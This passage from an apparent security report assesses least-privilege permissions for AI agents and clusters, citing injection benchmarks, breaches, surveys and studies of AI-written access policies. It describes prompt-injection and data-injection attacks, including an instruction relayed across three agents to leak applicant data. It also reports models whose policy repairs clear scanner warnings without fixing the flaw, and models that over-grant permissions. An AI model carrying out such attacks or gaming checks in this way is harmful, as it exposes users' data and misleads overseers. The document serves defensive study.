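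- Ma and colleagues had an AI model rewrite each attack over six rounds, seeing only how often it worked. It did not know which defence it faced. With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, more than half of these attacks succeeded against an undefended agent, compared with 7.7% against Progent.

The main attacks missing from these tests are those that use only actions the rules allow. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) comes closer to testing them by corrupting the data an agent relies on instead of giving it instructions. For example, an attacker might change the account number on an invoice that a user has asked an agent to pay. Paying the invoice is still what the agent is supposed to do. Progent cut the success rate of such attacks from 49.1% to 22.2%, CaMeL's normal mode let 23.1% succeed, and only CaMeL's strict mode stopped them all.

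Attackers can also exploit the handover between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each protected separately by CaMeL. The first read job applications from a database, the second summarised them, and the third sent the summary to a colleague on Slack. An instruction hidden in the database passed through the first two agents as untrusted data, but the third received it as part of its own instructions and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. This is another example of transitive reach. The researchers extended CaMeL to keep data and instructions separate between agents, and no attack in their benchmark succeeded against the extended version.

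In all these experiments, an outsider tricks an agent that has a fixed set of office tools. They don't cover a dishonest employee, an accident, or an agent that looks for ways around its limits on its own. An agent on a research cluster usually has a command line, and a rule that lets it run Python allows far more than a rule that lets it message one colleague. The results therefore support narrow permissions most strongly for agents with well-defined tasks and tools, and provide little evidence about coding or research agents on a training cluster.

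### Unused permissions and the Capital One breach

Real organisations have plenty of excess access to remove. In 2022, Unit 42 reported that 99% of the cloud users, roles and services it examined had permissions they had not used for 60 days. Microsoft reported in 2023 that cloud identities used about 1% of the permissions they held. Both companies sell products that find excess permissions, and their counts do not separate harmless permissions from dangerous ones.

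Figures like these suggest that operators could remove many permissions without stopping any work, but don't measure how much harm this would prevent. Some permissions are needed even though they are rarely used. A recovery program may need to write to a backup folder only once a year, and a 60-day record that missed that write would make the permission look unnecessary.

The 2019 breach at the US bank Capital One shows how much harm an unnecessary permission can do. An attacker found a misconfigured firewall program on the bank's rented cloud servers and made it request credentials from a local address. The cloud provider returned temporary credentials for the firewall's role. These let the attacker list and copy the contents of more than 700 storage folders, which held data on about 106 million people. Capital One had encrypted the data, but the stolen access also allowed decryption.

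A firewall has no obvious need to read customers' credit card applications. If its role had covered only its own settings and logs, the credential stolen in this attack would have been nearly useless. Narrow permissions would probably have prevented almost all of the harm, which included an $80 million fine and a $190 million settlement with customers. Correcting the firewall's settings or blocking the local address would also have stopped this attack, but only a narrower role would have limited the damage if someone had stolen the same credential another way.

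The Capital One breach shows that an over-broad role can lead to serious harm, but one case can't show how often that happens. People study this breach because it ended in disaster. They rarely investigate the many over-broad roles that no attacker finds, or report thefts that failed because the stolen credential could do nothing useful.

### Teleport's survey

In its 2026 survey of about 200 respondents, Teleport, a company that sells access controls for computing infrastructure, found that organisations with over-privileged AI systems had an incident rate of 76%, compared with 17% for those that applied least privilege.

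Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 59 percentage points. If each group had 100 respondents, the margin of error on the difference would be about 11 points in either direction. But a margin of error covers only the luck of the draw, and there are several other ways the gap could arise:

- Organisations that use AI more heavily have more opportunities for incidents, and are also more likely to have given their systems broad access.
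- An organisation that applies least privilege probably also installs updates faster, trains its staff better and tests more before deployment.
- An incident can change the answer about permissions. Somebody who has just investigated a leak knows that the AI had too much access, while somebody at a luckier company may never have checked.
- Respondents decide for themselves what counts as an incident and as least privilege.

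Differences in AI use could in principle produce the whole gap. Suppose 80% of heavy users and 10% of light users have an incident, whatever their permissions. If 94% of the over-privileged group and 10% of the least-privilege group are heavy users, their incident rates will be 76% and 17%. So uneven a split is unlikely, so AI use alone probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but combined with hindsight and better general security it could explain a large part. Teleport also benefits commercially from the result. The survey is a reason to investigate further, but the 59-point gap isn't reliable enough to use in calculating P.

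### A comparison that would measure the effect

A convincing test would assign permissions at random, so that careful teams don't end up mostly in one group. It would assign them to whole projects, each with its own accounts and storage, because jobs in the same project share credentials and a broad rule on one job could undo a narrow rule on another. Half of the projects would get narrow permissions at the start, and the rest would keep their existing ones until the trial ended.

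Measuring the benefit of narrow permissions by waiting for real breaches would take too long. In the earlier example, narrow permissions cut the yearly chance of a serious theft or deletion from 4% to 1%. To detect that difference reliably, researchers would need to observe about 425 clusters with narrow permissions and 425 without them for a year, which is more clusters than any AI developer has.

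Planned attacks are more practical. Testers would start with control of an ordinary job, a researcher's stolen login or an agent with a hidden goal, and would have a fixed amount of time to reach a marked file or an outside address. They should know the rules and be free to attack shared services such as the package mirror, as a real intruder would. If they succeeded in 40% of attempts under broad permissions and 20% under narrow ones, about 80 independent attempts in each group would be enough to detect the difference. Attempts on the same project are not independent, because they meet the same weaknesses. With ten attempts per project and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, each group would need about 155 attempts across 16 projects, which a large developer could manage.

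The trial should mainly measure the loss an attacker could cause, with model weights counting for more than old logs. It should also record the formula's other terms: legitimate jobs the rules stopped, flaws in the enforcement software, and credentials people shared to get around the rules. Otherwise, rules that blocked nearly all useful work could look successful, as Progent's low attack rate on AgentDyn would if nobody had counted completed tasks.

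A year is a sensible minimum for a trial of narrow permissions, because the rules go out of date as data sets move and people change projects. Testers could attack in the first, sixth and twelfth months to see whether the protection lasts.

Random assignment does not remove every source of bias. Narrow permissions often come with better logs, so the restricted projects could appear to have more incidents because staff notice more of them. The same outside team should therefore look for incidents in both groups. Researchers in the restricted group may also use unrestricted machines for work the permissions make difficult, and managers may grant exceptions to the busiest projects. The analysis should keep every project in its original group, even those granted exceptions, because an operator who adopts narrow permissions will have to grant exceptions too.

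A third group of projects would address the disagreement between supporters of narrow permissions and supporters of isolation. These projects would keep broad permissions internally, and the security team would spend as many hours isolating them from one another and closing network routes as it spends on narrowing permissions elsewhere. Comparing narrow permissions only with doing nothing would favour them unfairly, because the staff who write the rules could have used that time for other work.

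## How often the rules are wrong and what they cost

The formula for the net gain in security subtracts the harm from wrong rules (R) and from workarounds (W). Both depend on how people write permissions and on what they do when a permission blocks them. A rule can be too loose, allowing something the task does not need, as in the misconfigured evaluations that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, or too strict, blocking something the task needs. People can also work around a correct rule, for example by borrowing a colleague's broader credential.

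In the formula, a loose rule mostly lowers P, because it doesn't stop the harm it was written to prevent. A strict rule adds to R, and a bypassed rule adds to W. An administrator who hurries to fix a strict rule often makes it too loose.

### How errors accumulate

Small error rates add up over many rules. Suppose a cluster has 200 rules, each wrong with a probability of 0.5%, and that the errors are independent, so that one wrong rule makes no other rule more likely to be wrong. The chance that at least one rule is wrong is

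**1 − (1 − 0.005)^200 ≈ 63%**

To bring that chance below 10%, the administrators would have to get each rule wrong less than about once in 1,900 times.

Errors on a real cluster are not independent, because administrators rarely write each rule from scratch. *Hey, You Have Given Me Too Many Knobs!* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2015), a study of how people configure server software, points out that users of automated configuration tools share ready-made recipes. Suppose the 200 rules come from 10 templates, each used 20 times and each with a 0.5% chance of being wrong. The chance of any error falls to about 5%, but an error now affects 20 rules at once, so the average number of wrong rules is still one. Spare machines don't help much. According to Zhou's *Addressing Configuration Errors*, the same error very often ends up on thousands of nodes, so the machine that should take over from a failed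 one has the same fault.

Errors in one system can also cause failures in others. The Internet Society describes an analysis of about 251,900 posts about cloud security and privacy, written from 2008 to 2024 on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask each other for help. Authentication and access control were the most common difficulty, and mistakes there led to failures in networking, deployment and software development. The posts show what programmers find difficult, but not how often the rules on a working cluster are wrong.

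Most single errors probably do little harm. Dietrich, Krombholz and colleagues (2018) use "misconfiguration" for any human error in operating a system, and "security misconfiguration" for an error that lets an attacker affect the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A rule that lets an evaluation job read an extra folder of public test questions is wrong but harmless. If only 5 of the 200 rules protect something as valuable as unreleased model weights, the chance that at least one of them is wrong is about 2.5%, and an attacker would still have to find the mistake. The 63% figure is therefore a poor measure of danger, and a better reason to check the five important rules several times than to check all 200 once, provided the operator knows which five they are. Those five may include a rule about a package mirror, even though the mirror holds nothing secret.

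### How administrators fix denied access

Strict rules can weaken security when administrators fix a wrongful refusal by granting too much access. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) examined cases from administrators' online forums and mailing lists in which a system refused access to someone who should have had it. The fix granted too much access in 38.1% of the cases, according to *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes*, a later study by Shen, Shan and Zhou that builds on this one. Many of these excessive grants came from trial and error, as administrators changed one setting after another to get around the refusal.

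Shen and colleagues give an example from Vsftpd, a program for transferring files. A user could not download a video, and the log recorded only "Permission denied". The administrator gave everyone on the machine full access to the file, then changed its owner, then removed a list that restricted who could log in. None of this helped, because the cause was a setting that blocked files whose names matched a certain pattern. An administrator who leaves such failed fixes in place has loosened several rules without solving the problem.

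The 38.1% figure probably overstates how often this happens in routine work, because people ask strangers for help mainly when a problem is hard. The problem is still a concern for clusters, where a blocked job may hold hundreds of expensive GPUs while somebody looks for the cause.

Both studies attribute much of the problem to software that gives too little information. Shen and colleagues examined five widely used server programs and found the places in the code where each could refuse access. Depending on the program, between 14% and 65% of these places wrote nothing to the log at the default settings. NFS-Ganesha, which shares files over a network as a cluster's storage service does, was the worst. The messages that did exist often left out which person or program had been refused, what they had tried to do, or which file was involved. Most of the missing information was available in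 the same part of the code, so the developers could have included it with little effort.

Shen and colleagues then built SecLog, a tool that finds the missing messages and adds the relevant details. They gave 32 system administrators six real access problems. The administrators made 27 insecure fixes with the original messages and one with the improved messages, which also cut diagnosis time by 64% on average. The researchers were testing their own tool on a small group, but the difference is large. Developers of the server programs had accepted 70 of the 114 messages the team proposed, which suggests that the messages were also useful outside the experiment.

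Clusters have the same weakness, because a Kubernetes network policy cannot log the connections it blocks. A researcher may see only that a job stopped responding. The quickest way to find out whether the policy was responsible is then to open the network completely, and someone has to remember to restore the restrictions afterward.

### A usability test of SELinux and AppArmor

People also make mistakes when they write rules calmly and with instructions in front of them. In *Empowering End Users to Confine Their Own Applications*, Schreuders, McGill and Payne (2011) compared SELinux and AppArmor with FBAC-LSM, a system one of them had developed. FBAC-LSM lets a user choose a ready-made description, such as "Web Browser", and fill in a few details, like where to save downloads.

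The 39 participants were mainly information technology students and members of a Linux group and a security association. Their experience ranged from almost none to professional administration. Each used all three systems, in random order, after watching videos that explained them. They had to restrict the Opera web browser and a Tetris game without breaking either program. The researchers had secretly modified the game to behave like malicious software. Participants could spend about an hour on each system.

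The table gives the main results. The first two rows concern the browser.

| | SELinux | AppArmor | FBAC-LSM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Participants whose rules took effect | 7 of 31 (23%) | 25 of 38 (66%) | 35 of 39 (90%) |
| Participants whose rules took effect and let the browser run | 3 of 31 (10%) | 14 of 38 (37%) | 34 of 39 (87%) |
| Average usability score, out of 100 | 35 | 55 | 70 |
| Average time, both programs | 45 minutes | 29 minutes | 40 minutes |

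In the test, 11 of the 25 enforced AppArmor policies were so strict that the browser would not start. Another ten participants wrote AppArmor rules for the browser but left them in a mode that only records violations, most likely without realising it. The SELinux column leaves out seven virtual machines that froze at start-up, apparently because of the participants' own rules, so the true SELinux results were probably worse than the column shows.

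A more serious problem was that many participants approved the malicious game's attacks. AppArmor's set-up tool watches a program run, then asks the user to allow or deny each action it took, including any attacks. Of the participants who got AppArmor rules working for the game, 74% let it open the file that holds the system's scrambled passwords, and 68% gave it unrestricted network access. Some clicked "Allow" as fast as they could, which seems to explain why AppArmor took the least time. Security professionals and Linux administrators were among those who noticed nothing suspicious.

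FBAC-LSM did better largely because its users did not have to judge individual files. But an error in one of its ready-made descriptions spreads to every policy that uses it. For example, the "Web Browser" description mistakenly gave access to the settings of a different browser, Firefox. The developers could fix this error for everyone by changing one file.

The test's results are a poor estimate of error rates on a professional cluster. The test used software from around 2009, one of the researchers had created the winning system, and an hour is not long to learn SELinux. A cluster's administrators have more practice and can test rules over several weeks. The results are better evidence against the method of letting an untrusted program run and then approving a list of what it did. An operator who derives an agent's permissions from a record of its past actions is using the same method,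 and depends on a reviewer to recognise the one action in several hundred that the agent should not have taken.

### Too many settings and over-broad defaults

Schreuders and colleagues tested people who were trying to write rules, but many rules on a cluster come from settings that nobody changed. Xu and colleagues compared the settings of many thousands of customers of a commercial storage system with several hundred configurations of the Apache web server and the MySQL database. Of the storage system's 412 parameters, only 25 (6%) had been changed from the default by more than half of the customers, and 223 (54%) had been changed by fewer than 1%.

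The team also studied 620 problems reported by users of these three systems and of Hadoop, a data-processing system. Depending on the software, 17% to 49% of the problems came from users who could not find the right setting or did not know what to set it to. Among the errors for which the users' settings were known, 18% to 53% involved a default value that the user should have changed. In one Hadoop case, the default location for data was a temporary folder, and about a dozen machines lost their data when they restarted.

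Xu and colleagues calculated that the storage company could hide or remove 52% of the parameters while affecting fewer than 1% of its customers. They did not claim that errors would fall in proportion, because their data could not show that. Very few of the parameters that people had wrongly left at their defaults were rarely used ones, so removing those would help mainly by making the important parameters easier to find. Most of the settings had nothing to do with permissions, but the study shows that defaults often become permanent, even on systems run by professionals.

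This makes overly broad defaults on AI platforms a concern. In January 2026, the security company XM Cyber reported on Vertex AI, Google's service for building and running AI models. Vertex AI carries out tasks in a customer's project through service agents, which are identities that Google creates and manages. According to XM Cyber, the service agents' default permissions were so broad that a user with few permissions could gain much wider access through them. An audit of only people's permissions would have missed this, because the excess permissions belonged to the service agents. This is another case of transitive reach, but this time the default came from the cloud provider, so every customer who kept it had the same excess permissions.

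### Delayed work, outages and rules that nobody writes

A strict rule costs most when it stops a large job that nobody is watching. A job the size of the one on IBM's Vela cluster uses 768 GPUs, which cost about $2,300 an hour at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. If a missing permission stops the job at 2 a.m. and nobody corrects the rule until 9 a.m., the idle GPUs cost about $16,000, unless the scheduler gives them to other jobs in the meantime. Delays to people are smaller but more frequent. If 200 researchers each wait two hours a week for permissions, they lose 400 hours, equal to the working week of ten people, though many will find other work while they wait. Both calculations use invented figures, since operators do not usually publish how much time people lose to their access rules.

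There is more evidence on outages, but it covers configuration in general. In *Hardening Cloud and Datacenter Systems against Misconfigurations*, Xu counts misconfigurations among the dominant causes of catastrophic failures in cloud services. Xu and colleagues also collected older figures. At one large US storage company, configuration problems made up 27% of customer support cases and 31% of the most severe ones. At one of Google's main services, configuration errors were the second most important cause of disruptions. None of these sources separates permissions from other settings, such as memory limits and file paths, so the figures can't be used to estimate R directly.

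Missing permissions can also make outages worse. If an administrator removes a recovery program's rarely used write access, nobody may notice until the program has to restore a damaged file system. Xu notes that recovery mechanisms are often misconfigured.

Organisations can avoid these problems by not writing narrow rules, and many seem to do so. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* reports on a 2026 survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Most agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. But when they had to name their two main controls for AI, only a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, which ranked last, behind instructions built into the AI, outside containment and human oversight. Sixty-two percent also agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

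Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, which sells tools for restricting connections between systems, says the ranking is low because it is hard to decide what a new agent should be allowed to do, and nobody wants to disrupt the work that made it useful. He says organisations therefore plan to tighten the rules once they understand the agent better, but rarely do.

The ranking measures which controls respondents prioritise rather than which they use. They could name only two, so some of the three-quarters who did not name explicit permissions may have them too. Three in four organisations reported at least one AI-related security problem or warning sign in the past year, and about a quarter said an AI system had accessed data it should not have. The survey does not show how many of those cases explicit permissions would have prevented. It does suggest that the most common workaround may be postponement,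 which auditors would not find by looking for broken rules.

### Safe defaults

The best way to protect people who never change their settings is to make the defaults safe. Google's *Configuration Design and Best Practices* treats every setting as a question for the user, which is consistent with seeing a default as an answer supplied in advance. The findings of Xu and colleagues support this approach indirectly. If most users keep the default, changing it from "allow" to "deny" protects most of them without any work from them. Kubernetes already uses a "deny" default for new service accounts.

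A safe default can't specify which data set a training job needs. Xu and colleagues found that many of the settings nearly everyone changes describe the user's own environment, which the developer cannot know in advance. For these settings, a useful default is to refuse to start until someone supplies a value, and to explain what is missing. A default can also obstruct users without protecting them. In the usability test, SELinux's existing rule for the Tetris game offered no protection against the attacks the researchers simulated, and its conflicts with new rules prevented 22 participants from writing their own.

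### Version control and tests

Version control stores rules as text files and records every change, who made it and who approved it. OpenAI manages its research infrastructure this way. A team that discovers a bad rule can restore the previous version in minutes, and can see whether a temporary exception made during an emergency is still in place. This addresses the trial-and-error repairs in the access-denied study, because the record shows each failed attempt.

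Version control does not show whether a change is safe, so it works best with automatic tests. *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (Xiang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) found that access-control changes often receive no testing, or only improvised manual tests. The paper's method automatically tests such changes for risky effects, and it uncovered 168 previously unknown misconfigurations in 72 Docker images. This is good evidence that tests find real errors in web applications, but it does not show how many errors they miss or how well they would work across the several rule languages of an AI cluster.

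A simple set of tests for the job `eval-march` would confirm that it can read `datasets/march` and write its results, and that it cannot read `datasets/april`, publish a package or connect to an outside address. Administrators tend to omit the tests for forbidden actions, because no researcher complains when a forbidden action succeeds. An automated system can also spread a mistake to every node within minutes, so it is safer to apply a new rule to a few nodes first.

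### Trial modes

In a trial mode, the system records the actions a rule would have blocked but lets them go ahead. AppArmor and SELinux have such modes, and Kubernetes can apply its pod security levels in the same way. An operator can run a new rule in trial mode, correct it wherever it would have stopped legitimate work, and then enforce it.

How long the trial should last depends on the rarest action the job needs. If a job uses a permission once a month on average, at random times, a 30-day trial has a 37% chance of missing it and a 90-day trial has a 5% chance. For a yearly recovery exercise, one option is to run the exercise during the trial. If the trial misses an action, the log will have no record of it, whether an administrator or an AI model uses that log to draft the rules.

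The usability test only partly supports trial modes. A trial mode would have revealed the AppArmor rules that stopped the browser from starting. But 26% of participants never moved their browser rules out of the recording mode, so those rules protected nothing. Schreuders and colleagues found no such cases with FBAC-LSM, which enforced its rules unless the user turned them off. A trial on a cluster should therefore have an end date, after which enforcement starts automatically unless a named person extends the trial. If an agent might misbehave during the trial, the operator also needs to isolate the test environment, because the rule doesn't block anything yet.

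### Expiry dates

Software settings build up in much the same way as unneeded permissions. Xu and colleagues found that each release of a commercial storage system added about 14 parameters on average and removed about 2. Developers probably left old parameters in place partly because they were unsure about settings that someone else had introduced. Administrators who inherit an old list of permissions face the same uncertainty.

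Expiry dates limit the buildup of permissions. Suppose a team receives ten permissions a week and needs each for four weeks. At any time, about 40 are in use. Without removals, the team holds 520 after a year. If every permission expires after 13 weeks, the total levels off at 130, of which about 90 are unused. A shorter limit would reduce that number, but people whose work takes longer would have to renew more often.

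There seems to be no controlled study of how expiry dates affect breaches or lost work. OpenAI uses them for sensitive resources but has not published how often permissions lapsed while still needed. The risk is greatest for long training runs and recovery programs. Tying a permission to the life of a job avoids the problem for training runs, and a warning some days before expiry reduces it for recovery programs. Without these measures, an expiry date can suddenly make a correct rule too strict, and the administrator who gets the call may well grant a permanent permission to prevent a repeat.

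## Whether AI can write and maintain the rules

A shortage of labour to write and correct the rules causes many of the errors and delays that come with narrow permissions. Buck Shlegeris argued in *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* (Redwood Research, June 2024) that AI could make this labour cheap. Redwood Research works on AI control.

Shlegeris gives the example of a script that needs 100 lines of fine-grained permissions. A person has to write the lines, run the script, find out which permission it lacked and why, and try again. People avoid this work, but an AI model might do it very quickly. Shlegeris cites SELinux as evidence that the work puts people off, though he exaggerates in saying that hardly anyone outside the military uses it. Android phones and Red Hat servers run it by default, but mostly with rules that the supplier wrote, and few organisations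 write detailed rules of their own.

The formula for the net gain in security, N, does not include staff time, so cheaper labour doesn't raise N by itself. It helps if the operator uses that labour to write narrower rules that are also correct. Operators can automate the work in three main ways: deriving rules from a record of what a program does, checking rules with formal logic, or having a language model draft them.

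### Rules derived from a record

*KubeGuard* (2025) uses a language model to derive Kubernetes roles from the API server's audit log. The procedure has four main steps:

1. The job runs normally while the API server logs its requests.
2. The system groups the log entries to show which actions each service account took on which kinds of object.
3. The model compares this list with the account's existing role and removes permissions that the job did not use. If there is no role yet, it writes one.
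4. The administrator applies the new role.

Like a trial mode, a recording can miss rare actions. The 96-node job on Vela has about two node crashes a month, so a one-day recording has about a 94% chance of containing none. If the job started from scratch that day and no node crashed, it never read a checkpoint. Rules based on the recording would then omit permission to read checkpoints, and the job would fail the first time it tried to recover.

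Rules also have to cover future actions, but records contain only specific past ones. If `eval-march` opened 3,000 files in `datasets/march`, rules allowing only those files would block the next file somebody adds. A rule allowing everything under `datasets` would cover the new file, but also the April data. The log does not show which the owner intended.

Reading the program's source code avoids missing rare actions, because the code for recovering from a crash is there whether or not it has ever run. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) applied this approach to 789 applications written for AWS Lambda, Amazon's service for running short functions. The applications had 419 permissions on average and needed fewer than two. Just under half had any excess, so the average comes largely from applications whose rules used wildcards. In one application, five functions shared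 a set of six permissions, although each needed only one. Separate rules would have cut the total from 30 grants to 5.

*KubeCap* (2026) does something similar for Linux capabilities. It traces which system calls a container's code can reach, and uses a language model to find in the kernel's code which capability each call requires. But source code often omits the names of files and storage folders, which are filled in at run time. Agents are harder still to analyze, because they write much of their code during the task, after their permissions are set.

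*Aletheia* (2026) runs a coding agent's task with every permission requested in the project's rules, then repeats it with individual permissions removed to check whether the agent still finishes. Testing twenty permissions this way would take at least 21 runs, and more in practice, because an agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Removing one permission at a time can also mislead. If the agent can fetch a package from either of two servers, each permission looks unnecessary when removed alone, but removing both stops the task.

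### Checking rules with formal logic

Testing a policy with sample requests can only find errors in the samples. Formal analysis covers every possible request by turning the policy into a logical formula. In Amazon's policy language, a policy allows a request *r* if at least one "allow" statement matches it and no "deny" statement does:

**allowed(r) = (A₁(r) or A₂(r) or …) and not (D₁(r) or D₂(r) or …)**

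The administrator then writes a second formula, forbidden(r), for requests that nobody should be able to make. A program called a solver searches for a request that satisfies both formulas. If it finds one, the policy is too loose, and the request is an example of what it wrongly allows. If it proves none exists, the policy meets the requirement. Amazon Web Services analyses its customers' policies this way with an engine called Zelkova, which its Access Analyzer tool uses to find resources that outsiders can reach.

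Suppose a policy lets evaluation jobs read everything under `datasets` except `datasets/private`, but the requirement is that they never read the April data. A person testing by hand might try the private folder, see the refusal and stop. The solver would return a request to read a file in `datasets/april`, which the policy would allow.

A proof shows only that a policy meets a stated requirement, and somebody still has to write that requirement. Some requirements are general enough to write once. *ClawLess* (2026) requires that an agent's sandbox never has more permissions than the agent itself, and that the agent never has more than the program monitoring it. A solver can check this without information about the task, and can catch some bad policies that a model wrote. Requirements for a particular data set have to come from somebody who knows who should be allowed to read it.

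A proof about one policy also leaves out transitive reach. To prove that `eval-march` cannot reach the internet through the package mirror, the formula would have to include the mirror's behaviour.

*CloudFix* (Hall, Ungaro and Eiers, 2025) combines a solver with a language model to repair faulty policies. The user lists requests that the policy must allow or deny. The solver identifies the statements responsible for each wrong decision, the model proposes a new policy, and the solver checks it against the list. This repeats for up to five rounds. A policy that passes the check is guaranteed to decide correctly only on the listed requests, so it can still be too broad.

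### Drafting with a language model

A language model can start from less exact material, such as documentation. Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reparo*, had models write complete policies for 228 software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code:

1. A search program collects code, comments and documentation about who may do what. It leaves out the developers' own policy so that the model cannot copy it.
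2. A model drafts a policy, with the policy language's grammar and some corrected mistakes as guidance.
3. The language's official validator checks the draft, and the model repairs it using the error messages.
4. A second model, from a different company, reads the same material and writes test requests with the expected decisions.
5. The policy engine runs the tests. Where the policy and a test disagree, the second model rechecks the test against the material.

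Other researchers have tested models on narrower tasks. *TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) gave models a cloud configuration and a warning from a security scanner, and asked for a minimal fix. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) had models choose which of 15 permissions an agent would need for an office task.

| Test | Model | Result | Errors |
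|---|---|---|---|
| Hall and colleagues: repair 282 Amazon policies | CodeLlama 7B | 84% fully repaired with 10 listed requests, 54% with 30, 2.5% with 50 | Both kinds, including lost conditions and missing "deny" statements |
| Alsaid and colleagues: fix 96 cloud configurations | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 83% cleared the warning | Too loose: 10 of 14 real-world fixes examined closely left the flaw in place |
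| Noyan: choose permissions for 100 tasks | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Exactly right on 47% to 58% | Too loose on 42%, too strict on 11% |
| Noyan: same tasks | RoBERTa-large, a small model trained for the purpose | Exactly right on 56% to 77% | Too loose on 23%, too strict on 21% |
| Mostofa and colleagues: write policies for 228 projects | Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76% to 99.6% of test decisions matched, depending on the policy language | Both kinds possible; the match rate does not separate them |

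The ranges for Noyan's tests are wide because a model can grant too much and too little on the same task.

Writing and testing policies has become cheap. Mostofa and colleagues spent about five minutes and at most $1.57 on each project. After repairs, at least 99% of their policies passed validation, whereas 41% to 56% of the developers' own policies failed, depending on the language. These failure rates don't measure security mistakes, though, since one well-known project's policy files failed only because a small configuration file was missing.

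A valid policy can still produce the wrong access decision. The models did best in OpenFGA, where most test decisions depended on at most one condition. In the other two languages, Cedar and Rego, more than a third of the tests involved six or more conditions, and the policies produced the expected decision about 76% to 87% of the time. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) found a similar weakness in translations of 372 plain-language policies into Rego. A single prompt produced correct rules for 15% of them, and a pipeline that split each policy into parts and tested the result reached 50%.

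Mostofa and colleagues' match rates are an imperfect measure of how often the policies are wrong, because the tests can be wrong or incomplete. People who reviewed 390 of the tests judged 92% to 97% of them correct, depending on the language. But the tests from any one model exercised only about half to three-quarters of each set of policies. The two models also read the same documents, so a misleading comment could cause the same mistake in both the policy and the test.

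An example from Mostofa and colleagues shows how a policy can pass its tests and still widen access. In a photo-sharing application, the developers' rule let one named user view an album, but the generated rule let any logged-in user view it. Mostofa and colleagues consider this a sensible generalisation. It may be for a public photo album, but it would be a serious error for a folder of model weights that only the named user was approved to read.

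### Why model-written rules tend to be loose

Alsaid and colleagues call a repair deceptive when it clears the warning without fixing the problem, though nothing in their study suggests that the models meant to deceive. The models changed the text so that it no longer matched the pattern the scanner was looking for. In nine such repairs of the same warning, the configuration kept a wildcard that gave access to every resource. The study used older models, one attempt per repair and a prompt that did not explain the purpose of the check, so current models with better instructions may do better.

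Vague requests have a similar effect. *LLM-Driven Auto Configuration for Transient IoT Device Collaboration* (2025) describes research in which models wrote Amazon policies without being given examples. The policies tended to be too permissive, largely because the prompts left out details. *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models handled simple specifications well but needed carefully structured prompts to write precise policies.

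Newer models do not necessarily solve this. *FORTIS* (2026) tested how ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, chose among an agent's skills, which come with different levels of privilege. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) summarise the result as substantial over-privilege, which got worse when requests were incomplete. The prompt for choosing a skill did not mention least privilege, which may explain part of the problem.

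The operator can partly control the balance between granting too many permissions and granting too few. In Noyan's test, the models gave each permission a confidence score, and the operator set the minimum score for granting it. A stricter cutoff for every permission reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's excess permissions, weighted by risk, by 40%, but doubled the share of tasks that lacked a needed permission from 11% to 22%. Before the experiment, Noyan had set a standard for practical use that required fewer than 10% of tasks to be blocked and average precision (the share of granted permissions that were needed) to be at least 90%. Neither model met both conditions at any setting.

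A person who reviews AI-written rules may miss errors. *Playing in the Sandbox* (2025), a study of how developers use seccomp, describes a developer who had ChatGPT write a filter. The developer trusted the filter, even though it allowed a system call that starts other programs and gave more access than the application needed. Seccomp rules are long and technical, which makes them tempting to delegate and hard to check.

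### GPT-4 in OpenAI's access system

OpenAI gave GPT-4 a smaller task in AccessManager. When an employee searches for a resource, such as a storage folder, the model suggests existing roles that would give access to it. This is meant to direct employees to specific roles instead of the broad ones they already know. The employee can reject the suggestion, and the request still needs any approvals the policy requires.

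Choosing from a list is safer than writing new rules, because the model cannot create a permission that nobody has defined. But the list has to contain a narrow role, which people still have to write. OpenAI has not published how often the suggestions were right, how often employees followed them, or whether roles became narrower as a result. The system shows that a large AI developer found the idea practical in 2024, when models were much weaker, but not that a model can maintain a cluster's rules.

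### Changing how people work

Some people who replied to Shlegeris doubted that writing rules was the main obstacle. One objection was that good permission management means finding ways for people to do their jobs with less access, rather than listing the access they use now. Suppose a researcher copies a model's weights to another machine to study one layer. Rules derived from a record of this work would allow the copying. A reviewed function like those RAND proposed could instead return the layer's output without copying the weights.

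AI also can't make a research team accept the rules, even if it writes them perfectly. People dislike changing their habits, especially when a change adds steps, and AI developers are in a hurry and afraid of losing staff to competitors.

The reply is that AI can also reduce the work of the redesign. Engineers build tool proxies mainly for the most sensitive tasks, because each proxy takes time and detailed knowledge of the system. If a model could build the proxies, operators could cover more tasks. People might also switch willingly if asking an AI to do something were faster than doing it by hand. This is plausible, but only if the AI is good at the work itself, which is harder than being good at writing permissions.

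### The rule-writer as a target

Intruders already look for system administrators' accounts because those accounts can grant access to everything else. A model that grants permissions is worth attacking for the same reason. An attacker may only need to find a message that gets the model to grant access, and an employee who works with it every day is well placed to do so. Shlegeris set aside the further possibility that the model itself might be working against its operator.

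Noyan's design addresses part of this problem. The model predicts an agent's permissions from the task description before the agent starts, so a malicious web page that the agent reads later cannot change them. Someone who can alter the task description can still influence the permissions, and Noyan expects the model to grant too much in that case. Systems that judge actions during a task are more exposed to manipulation. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) examined three command-line coding agents and found a model-based permission monitor that receives text the agent controls.

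A fixed ceiling limits what a deceived model can grant. In Noyan's design, each department's agents have a maximum set of permissions that the model cannot exceed. The ceilings alone removed 28% of the risk-weighted permissions, and adding the model raised this to 84%, though this count includes some permissions that tasks needed. An attacker who gets past the model therefore regains most of what the model had removed. Noyan also tested a ban on dangerous combinations of permissions. Without the model, the ban cut the ceilings in three departments by another 12% to 14%, but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks.

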